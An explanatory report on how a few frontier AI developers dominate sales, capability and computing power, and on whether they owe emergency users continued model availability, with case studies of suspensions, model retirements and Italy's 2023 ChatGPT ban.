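# Dependence on a few frontier AI developers and their duties to keep models available in emergencies

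## Frontier models and the ways users reach them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A general-purpose model can draft text, write computer code, interpret images and operate other software, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as ranking search results. A handful of private companies train the frontier models and decide who may use them. Armed forces, hospitals and laboratories now work with these models, and some may come to rely on a model so heavily that they could not replace it in time if they lost it. This raises the practical and legal question of whether the companies must keep their models available to such users during a war, an attack, a disaster or a health crisis.

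A developer is the company that trains a model and decides how to offer it. As of December 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. Anthropic's current models, presented in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), date from 9 November. OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-6.2 Astra, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as a frontier model for a customer's hardest projects. Google has the Gemini family. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish strong models that anyone may download.

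Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that people inside both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A US executive order of June 2026, analysed in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the British defence think tank RUSI, provides for a voluntary government preview of new models before release. Any rule about keeping models available therefore has to specify whether it covers only the models a company already sells or also those it withholds.

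### Weights and the machines that run them

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the model works through billions or trillions of examples in training, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake so that it does better. The weights store what the model has learned. People can copy them like other data, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

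The computing power is the harder part. Bengio and colleagues report that training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training happens before anyone uses the model, but using it also takes computing power, because every answer requires a new calculation with the weights, which engineers call inference.

A model with 500 billion weights, a hypothetical but plausible size, fills one terabyte if each weight is stored in two bytes. That is dozens of times the memory of an ordinary laptop, and the chips running the model must hold all of it in memory to answer quickly. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest design, each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or a trillion operations in total, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand trillion. Many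 designs use only some of the weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic, but they still need all the weights in memory to answer quickly.

Recent models need more computing power because they generate many tokens of intermediate steps before they answer. A large customer also has thousands of people and programs sending requests at once. A ministry that received a copy of a model's weights on the first day of a war would still have to find the chips, electricity and staff to run it.

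What a user calls "the model" usually includes other parts. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers often add filters that block harmful requests or answers. If the login service or one of the filters fails, the user loses access even though the model's weights are intact.

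### Hosted access

Users usually reach the strongest models through hosted access. The weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and the user sends a request over a network and gets an answer. Some people type into an application. Organisations more often connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. Some developers also let customers adapt a hosted model to their own needs.

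The developer has the most control under this arrangement. It can correct a fault for every user at once, which Bengio and colleagues count as a safety advantage of closed models, but it can also change behaviour that users were content with. It also sets the speed and price of the service. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, and an optional fast mode, up to 2.5 times as quick, costs double. The model's weights don't determine these terms. A developer short of chips could instead lower the limits for everyone or serve some customers before others.

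Developers decide separately who may use a model. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic therefore offers Fable to all users, while organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research or cyber defence must apply. A laboratory that lost its approval for Mythos could still use Fable. Whether Fable would be adequate would depend on how often its safeguards interfered with the laboratory's work, and they might do so constantly if the laboratory studied dangerous pathogens.

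Users often reach a model through a cloud company rather than its developer. Microsoft, for example, sells access to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 through Foundry, its platform for building on AI models (Microsoft, 2026). A cloud host can slow or stop the service if it suspends a customer's account, runs out of machines or has an outage. The host cannot retrain the model, but its failure can cut off a customer in an emergency just as the developer's can.

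Governments can also cut off hosted access by giving orders to the developer or the host. In June 2026, a US directive against foreign access led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all customers, as RUSI recounts. Users can therefore lose a hosted service through a decision by the developer, the host or a government.

### A copy on the customer's own network

Some customers cannot send their data to a developer's computers. Military and intelligence agencies keep secret material on classified networks, which are cut off from the public internet. A model can work with that material only if a copy runs inside the network. Scientific American reports that in late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by the software company Palantir, with a security level up to "secret", and that by public accounts Claude was the first large language model to operate within classified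 systems. Anthropic's chief executive says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company was also the first to bring frontier models to the National Laboratories, the US government's large research centres. A private firm could make a similar arrangement for its own data centre if the developer agreed.

How much control the developer keeps over such a copy became a point of dispute in 2026, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios, 2026) describes a court filing in which the company stated that it can neither see what a model does nor shut it down once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company also pointed out that the Pentagon can test each model before using it. Anthropic was describing its own product as a party to the case, but its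 account is technically plausible because a developer cannot send commands to a model on a network with no outside connection.

The appeals court nevertheless ruled for the Pentagon in September 2026, by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" and so prevent Claude from doing work that the department considers authorised and necessary. The trade association CCIA criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It says the majority considered what Anthropic does, not why, and so did not require hostile intent. Judge Henderson, dissenting, replied that this reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the department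 finds unreasonable.

The filing and the ruling can both be right about the technology. A developer may be unable to alter or disable a copy that already runs on a closed network, yet still decide what the next version will refuse to do. The installed copy keeps working after a dispute but gradually becomes outdated. How much that matters depends on the task. An older model may summarise reports well enough for years, but a team defending networks against attackers with newer models could be at a disadvantage within months.

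The network or platform operator can also slow the copy down or switch it off, and so can the customer's own government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. The court found for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The appeals court's decision, which concerned a designation under a different law, lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. An official who relies on an installed copy could therefore lose it without any action by the developer.

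### Open weights

Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama. These models are not necessarily open source, because many developers withhold the training data and code, and some attach licence conditions.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all control over the model. Bengio and colleagues stress that no one can recall weights after publication. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where people share models and code, can take a model down, but copies that users have already saved keep working. The developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it. A saved copy appeals to a hospital that fears a sudden loss of service, though the hospital has to find and repair faults itself or pay someone to do so. Criminals can also strip out the safeguards and keep the altered model, which is one reason developers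 might hesitate to publish their strongest weights.

A user who has a model's weights but rents the machines to run it still depends on the cloud company. This dependence is weaker than with a closed model, because the user can move the weights to another host if one has capacity. Only a user who owns enough chips and can power them can run the model day to day without relying on outside companies. Even then, a government can forbid its own agencies to use the model.

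The other limit is capability. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. Louise Marie Hurel, writing for RUSI, notes that the often-cited lag of months rests on data that are open to challenge. She reports that some open models have nearly caught up on cybersecurity tests, but closed models still have the most advanced reasoning about how to exploit software flaws. Several governments appear to find the gap tolerable. Singapore's national programme, for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Hurel expects restrictions on American models to push more countries the same way.

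### A duty and a power

An availability duty is a binding obligation on a company to keep a service running, restore it after a failure, or supply it to a given user. A statute or contract can impose this duty, which binds the company before a crisis begins. A power is legal authority for a government to act once a crisis has begun, for instance by ordering a company to deliver goods or forbidding it to deal with certain customers.

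The difference in timing matters because computing capacity takes time to arrange. Suppose a group of hospitals uses a hosted model to sort patient records, and an attack disables the data centre where the model runs. A company with a duty to restore the service within an hour would have had to reserve machines elsewhere and practise the switch. If the government has only a power, it can order the company to restore the service, but the company can comply only if it can find spare chips. A power is more flexible, however. Those who draft a duty must specify beforehand which services and users it covers, whereas officials with a broad power might be able to apply it to a case nobody foresaw, perhaps including one that involves a model the company had never released.

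ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that in 2026 Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private production for national defence. He wanted Anthropic to remove safeguards from its model, so the threat concerned the model's behaviour, not its availability. He also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. The directive of June 2026 also rested on a legal power, but it stopped a service. A duty to customers would probably have helped them little in that case, because a company can hardly be at fault for obeying a lawful order to suspend access.

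Voluntary promises belong to neither category. During the dispute, Anthropic said that if the Pentagon chose another provider, it would help with the change and keep its models available "for as long as required" on the terms Anthropic had proposed. The offer was public and conditional, and no law required it.

Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) asks who sets the rules once the state cannot do without a private technology, and compares AI to earlier US conflicts over railways in wartime and steel during industrial mobilisation. For frontier models, the answer depends on why so few companies have them and what those companies owe their users in an emergency.

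## Why a few companies hold the strongest models

A few companies can dominate frontier AI in sales, capability or computing power, and the figures for these differ a good deal. Sales indicate how many customers would lose service if one company failed. Capability determines whether another company's model could do the same work, and computing power limits how many of those customers the other company could take on.

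### Sales

Three companies received 88% of what businesses paid to use models through an API in late 2025, according to Menlo Ventures' 2025 report on generative AI in business. Anthropic had 40% of the spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Meta, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller suppliers shared the remaining 12%. The figures exclude other spending, such as ChatGPT subscriptions.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, has invested in Anthropic, so it has a reason to favor this result. In November 2025 it surveyed 495 US decision-makers and asked how they divided their AI work among models. It weighted the answers by the size of each application and compared the totals with published accounts where it could.

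Another venture firm, a16z (Andreessen Horowitz), polled 100 executives and got a different ranking, with OpenAI first at about 56% of enterprise spending on models. The Decoder points out that a16z has invested in OpenAI, so both firms ranked a company they had backed in first place. The samples may explain part of the gap, since Menlo's figures include applications built by start-ups, whereas every company in a16z's poll had revenue of at least $500 million.

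Economists summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10², or 1,000. For Menlo's 2025 shares, the three leaders contribute:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The other 12% would add 144 points if one company had all of it and almost nothing if hundreds of companies shared it. The index was therefore between 2,770 and about 2,910.

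The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index exceeds 1,800. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission then presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' market shares, so Google, with 21%, would have exceeded that threshold by buying a company with 3% (2 × 21 × 3 = 126). The test applies only to mergers, so it does not cover a developer that grows by attracting customers. The disagreement about who leads does not affect the classification, because OpenAI's 56% share in a16z's poll alone contributes 3,136 points (56²).

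The market has since become more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the next edition of the report, gives Anthropic 55% of enterprise API spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The squares of these shares add up to 4,067, and the last 5% can add at most 25. Open-weight models had 4% of the spending but 19% of the usage, presumably because they cost so much less, so an index based on usage would be lower. If the three companies divided the other 81% of usage in proportion to their sales, the index would be roughly 2,950 before adding the open models, which is still far above the threshold.

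### Capability and computing power

Test scores, rather than market shares, show which companies are near the top in capability. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156 and Meta's Muse Spark scored 155. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives margins of error for these scores that overlap heavily. The four American companies were so close that a customer who cared only about general ability might have chosen any of them. The best open-weight model at the time, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152.

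The same pattern held on another composite benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the index's top ten models for 1 September, of which the first four were closed and the next four had open weights.

How concentrated computing power appears depends on whether one counts the companies that use the chips or those that own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. Their totals add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had put the world's working stock at 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents, depending on how long new chips take to install. The five developers' share would then be between 38% and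 51%, and the author judged that it was probably under half. Second-tier developers, open-weight models and non-language uses such as recommendation systems probably account for much of the rest.

| Company | Enterprise API spending, late 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Enterprise API spending, November 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Computing power used, December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents, with 90% range (Epoch AI) |
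|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google (for computing, Google DeepMind only) | 21% | 9% | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta (for computing, its Superintelligence Labs only) | no separate figure | no separate figure | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | no separate figure | no separate figure | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

Ownership of AI computing power is highly concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them, so the company with the largest share of sales runs its models almost entirely on other companies' machines.

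### How the leaders stay ahead

A new developer has to spend heavily before it has anything to sell. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Both sums include the cost of serving customers as well as developing models. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and service in 2025, and its cloud bill that year was $16 billion, according to press reports, so research and training took perhaps $8 billion. In 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, most of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments rather than final training runs, so a company that hopes to match OpenAI has to pay for failed experiments too.

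These costs do not depend on how many people use the model. A developer with the same research costs as OpenAI but a tenth of its revenue would have to spend ten times as large a share of its revenue on research.

Catching up takes less computing than leading, however. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much computing to train, though it marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative. Using more computing does not guarantee a lead either. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computing on Grok 4 as OpenAI used on GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scores 147. Training cost is therefore a better explanation for why few companies are first with a new capability than for why few have it half a year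 later.

Chips and electricity are a separate obstacle, because even a company with enough money can't get them immediately. OpenAI's data centres had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, and suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were the main cause. Anthropic is paying xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and part of a second one. A latecomer has to bid against offers of this size. The deal also shows that owning chips is not enough, because xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic even though the two were competitors.

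There is less evidence on the role of staff. Few people have run very large training projects, and companies compete hard for them. In 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages. By April 2026, Meta had a model, Muse Spark, that scored within about four points of the best model on Epoch AI's index. This suggests that a company as rich as Meta can return to the frontier by hiring. A company or public body that cannot pay such salaries would find it harder, though one recruiting campaign is little evidence of how scarce these people are.

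Income from a model that sells well helps pay for the next one. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that it had passed $65 billion by August. Menlo Ventures estimates that, across the industry, each dollar spent developing models in 2026 brought in $1.70 of revenue. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have far less AI income to reinvest.

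The income comes from few customers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1% of the business customers of Ramp, a payments company, account for 80% of what the group pays OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of that 1% are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services firms. Spending on tokens grew by only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October. If those firms cut back together, the two developers would have less to spend on new models and on the machines that keep existing services running.

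Cloud companies provide virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI's main suppliers have been Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's have been Amazon and Google, though both developers have since added others. Epoch AI says both are also interested in owning machines. When a cloud company sells access to Claude on its own platform, Anthropic pays for the computing and also gives up a share of the revenue. Some cloud companies are also investors. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, although Google also competes with it.

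*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that such ties may make concentration worse. It names vertical integration, in which one company works at several levels of the industry, and circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a developer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. A start-up without a cloud partner gets neither the investment nor the early access to chips. The ties also mean that two developers who look independent to customers may rent computing power from the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic both now rent from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, so an outage or shortage at one of these could affect both.

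The last cause is that developers do not sell all their models. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because the model had found so many unknown and exploitable software flaws, and Mills later reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI hold much stronger models in-house. A company can use such a model for its own research. In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices an outside customer would pay, had been doubling roughly every month. That figure measures how much the researchers use the tools, not how much faster they work. A competitor would have to pay customer prices for a released model and could not get an unreleased one at all.

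### Why governments and universities did not build their own

Private companies have led AI development from an early stage, while people are still discovering what the technology can do. In nuclear energy, by contrast, academics supplied the first ideas, the US government then led development through the Manhattan Project, and private companies entered after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, according to CNAS.

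Budgets alone almost explain why universities don't have the strongest models. The US National Science Foundation, which funds research across nearly all the sciences, had about $9 billion for fiscal 2024. Anthropic spent more than that on computing in one quarter of 2026. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million and has about 5,400 chips of roughly H100 class. OpenAI was using the equivalent of some 320 such machines at the end of 2025. Universities can still do valuable work with less. A Swiss public consortium, as Mozilla describes, trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, training data and code, although it is not a frontier model.

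The US government could have afforded a frontier programme. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or around $30 billion in today's money, and the US defence budget exceeds $800 billion a year. But the government would have had to commit tens of billions of dollars before anyone knew what the models would be good for, while private investors were already willing to take that risk. OpenAI also tripled its data-centre power each year from 2023 to 2025, a pace that legislatures setting budgets a year or more ahead would have struggled to match. Public pay scales make it hard to compete for researchers to whom Meta was offering enormous compensation. And once companies were selling good models, officials could buy most of what they wanted.

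A government that runs its own AI laboratory can order it to serve hospitals first in a crisis, but a government that is a customer needs a contract or a legal power to require this. CNAS warns that if any one provider became too big to fail, the state might lose some of its ability to protect national security. It asks US regulators to define how much concentration is acceptable at each level of the industry. But it also says that a market with many suppliers would make it harder to control access to dangerous capabilities and to agree on safety practices.

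### Rivalry, prices and the open-weight lag

The leading companies can still lose share quickly. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% two years later, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Google tripled its share by 2025 and then lost more than half of it within a year. SpaceXAI may be next to gain. Among Ramp's business customers, 6.3% paid SpaceXAI in October 2026, up 2.2 percentage points in one month, while 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Many businesses pay more than one. Kharazian expects a three-way race. A market can score above 4,000 on the concentration index and still have fierce competition, because the index doesn't measure how quickly companies change places.

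The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21% in a month, although some of that may come from customers moving to cheaper models. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear among investors that good open-weight models could make AI models interchangeable and ruin the leading developers' margins. So far, many buyers still pay for the best models. The top models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of AI spending among Ramp's customers in October, slightly more than the month before. Falling prices help customers in normal times but may not in an emergency, because a developer with thin margins has less reason to keep spare machines for one.

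Open-weight models are the most serious challenge to the idea that a few companies control the technology. Raschka (2026) published the latest measurement of their lag behind closed models, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, on 3 December. The first publicly available closed model to reach the current score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since because no better open-weight model has appeared. On the index used for this comparison, Kimi has 337 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, has 368.

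Earlier measurements mostly gave longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Three months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) treated this result as the end of the American lead, but Raschka's broader index put Kimi K3 95 days behind overall at its release.

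The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where it might matter most to a user under attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Closed models had improved unusually fast earlier in the year, and some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded came in April.

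The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as China's Kimi. An agency that wants open weights as a fallback but is not allowed to use Chinese models would have to accept a lag of about six months.

All these measurements compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka cautions that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and his index does not include the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back. Open models therefore probably trail the leading developers' best models by more than three months, but outsiders cannot measure the gap.

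## When use of a model becomes dependence

Only some users can replace a newer model with one three months behind the frontier, depending on what they use it for and how long the work can wait. A developer's customer count is therefore a poor measure of how many customers depend on it.

Use means that someone gives a model work to do. A press officer who asks a model to tighten a speech is using it, and if the service fails she can do it herself. Reliance begins when people plan on having the model. Suppose a tax office lets most of its translators go because a model now drafts its letters to foreign residents. A failure would delay the letters, but the delay does little harm if a competing model can take over the next morning. Reliance becomes dependence when the user could not replace the model in time, or could do so only with intolerable losses. A team defending a hospital's network might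 be dependent if it uses a model to sort thousands of alerts an hour, has never tried a second model, and comes under attack on the day the first one fails.

A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown alone stops a whole system. An office that writes its newsletter with one model and has no backup has a single point of failure, but it doesn't depend on the model because it can simply skip an issue. A single point of failure can also be hard to see. Five hospitals might buy triage software from five vendors and believe they have spread their risk, although all five programs send their requests to the same model.

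Researchers sometimes use "dependence" to mean a psychological state instead. The questionnaire in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) asks software engineers how often they have used AI tools to reduce restlessness. It has separate questions about overreliance, such as whether they would put model-written code into production without human review. An engineer could answer "never" and "no" and still be unable to meet a deadline without the model. Another item is closer to dependence as defined here. It asks engineers to imagine arriving at work without their AI tools and describe the effect on their daily tasks.

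### What a cut-off costs

A simple formula captures most of what a user loses:

loss = v × (s + g × (T − s)) + C

Here v is the value of the work per day and T is the number of days the cut-off lasts. The user loses all of this value for the first s days, until the fallback starts working, and a share g of it for the remaining days; s cannot exceed T. C is the one-off cost of switching, such as rewriting and testing software.

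Take some invented numbers. A cut-off lasts 19 days, the fallback works after 3, and a tenth of the value is still missing with the fallback:

3 + 0.1 × (19 − 3) = 4.6

The loss is 4.6 days of value plus C. If a day's work is worth $100,000 and switching costs $50,000, the total is $510,000. A user with no fallback would lose all 19 days, or $1.9 million. Starting the fallback one day sooner would save 0.9 days of value, while a perfect fallback (g = 0) that still took three days to start would save 1.6 days.

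In an emergency that lasts hours, the loss depends almost entirely on s. Suppose the same user loses the model for 12 hours during a cyberattack. A fallback that takes three days to start would come too late to help, so the user would lose all 12 hours of value however good the fallback was. If it started after one hour, the loss would be 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.1 hours of value. Even a fallback that lost half the value would limit the loss to 6.5 hours if it started that quickly. An hour of work is also likely to be worth far more during an attack than on an ordinary day.

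The formula is crude. It counts delayed work as lost, although translators can catch up the following week. It also leaves out who bears the loss. If patients bear most of it, a hospital may spend too little on a fast fallback. Over the years, s can grow if staff lose the skill to do the work by hand, which is a particular worry in medicine.

### How fast users find a fallback

The US directive of June 2026 made Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest general model, unavailable for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treated this as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some people but not for similar others. The study followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 who had used an older model, Opus 4.8, but never Fable 5.

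The first group switched quickly, with Fable 5's share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) falling from 82% to under 1% and about three quarters naming Opus 4.8 instead. These developers opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. The share merged into the project within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the study found no clear effect. After the suspension ended, only 27% of their pull requests named Fable 5.

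For these developers, s was about a day at most and g was close to zero. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so nobody had had time to reorganise their work around it, and the fallback was another Anthropic model in the same tool. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if developers lost Anthropic altogether. The outcome measure is also lenient. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, the developers who wrote them had merged 95% themselves, which shows that they considered the work finished but not that it was good.

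Hua suspects that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do. Customers who wanted Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5 for harder work may have lost more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors four days into the suspension. A newer model can make a large difference in finding software flaws, though the reported frustration doesn't show how much these customers lost.

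Switching models takes much longer for software that calls a model automatically than for a person at a keyboard. Developers regularly retire old models on dates announced in advance, after which requests to those models fail. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date. Of those late changes, only 9% came within a week of the shutdown and 27% within a month. Popular projects were no more likely than obscure ones to switch on time.

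Only some of the late changes followed a breakdown. Two people read a sample of them and classed 40% as repairs to a working service and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Some of the applications were probably not in use. Still, s was often a matter of weeks, although the cut-off dates had been published.

One reason is that 94% of the changes involved editing source code, because programmers had written the model's name directly into it. Someone also has to notice the failure before anyone can fix it, and in some programs the failure was hidden. After losing its model, one breed-identification tool returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

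The median size of the change gives a rough idea of C:

| Type of application | Files changed | Lines added | Share of changes after the shutdown (uncorrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agent that uses other software | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Looks up documents before answering | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a model adapted with the customer's own data | 14 | 693 | 65% |

An adapted model takes the most work to replace because the customer has to repeat the adaptation on a new one. Counting the lines of code that must change underestimates the work for a hospital or a ministry, which would also have to test the new model and perhaps get approval for it.

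Only 3% of the changes were in code that already had a layer for switching between models. Those changes were fairly small, but 70% still came after the shutdown. A switching layer therefore lowers C but has little effect on s unless someone has set it to switch automatically and tested that it does. Longer notice appears to help more. For one OpenAI service with a year's notice, 13% of the changes were late, compared with 89% for Anthropic models with 60 to 114 days' notice. Kim points out that leaving the OpenAI service required a rewrite, which may have encouraged people to plan. An attack or a sudden government order, however, comes without notice.

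### How much work is lost without one

Programmers in Italy lost ChatGPT on short notice at the end of March 2023, when the country's data protection authority blocked it over privacy concerns. It had launched about four months earlier, and the block lasted four weeks. The first study of the episode, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), found that software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation fell by around 50% over the first two business days and then recovered. Releases are rare, however, and broader measures of the same users' activity showed no significant change.

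The two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compares over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four workdays before the ban and four after it. They found no significant overall effect on output, though Italians closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes). Less experienced users produced more. The chance of their producing anything on a given day rose by about two percentage points from a base of 23%, and projects accepted more of their code. The economists suggest that beginners had been losing time to faulty answers they couldn't recognise as faulty. For such users v would be negative, so they would gain from a cut-off.

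Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban. They measured productivity as the total number of new projects, saved code changes and pull requests. It fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban. Among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

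Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other study's short window, but that cannot fully explain it, because their own estimate for the first week alone is a drop of about 8%. The studies also used different comparison countries and definitions of a novice. They found opposite results for beginners, and neither study establishes why.

The studies also disagree about which fallbacks were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024. If those dates are right, Italians had no rival chatbot during the block, although they could still use GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code. If many had turned to Copilot, the losses should have been smaller in programming languages that it fully supported, but Bonabi and colleagues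 found no meaningful difference. Searches for ways around the block jumped within days, so some people never lost ChatGPT, and the true effect of losing it was probably larger than either study measured.

Investors seem to have expected worse damage than a 6.4% drop in code. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that share prices of Italian firms with high exposure to the technology fell by about 9% relative to less exposed firms during the ban. But share prices reflect fears about the future as well as work already lost, and investors could not know that the ban would last only four weeks.

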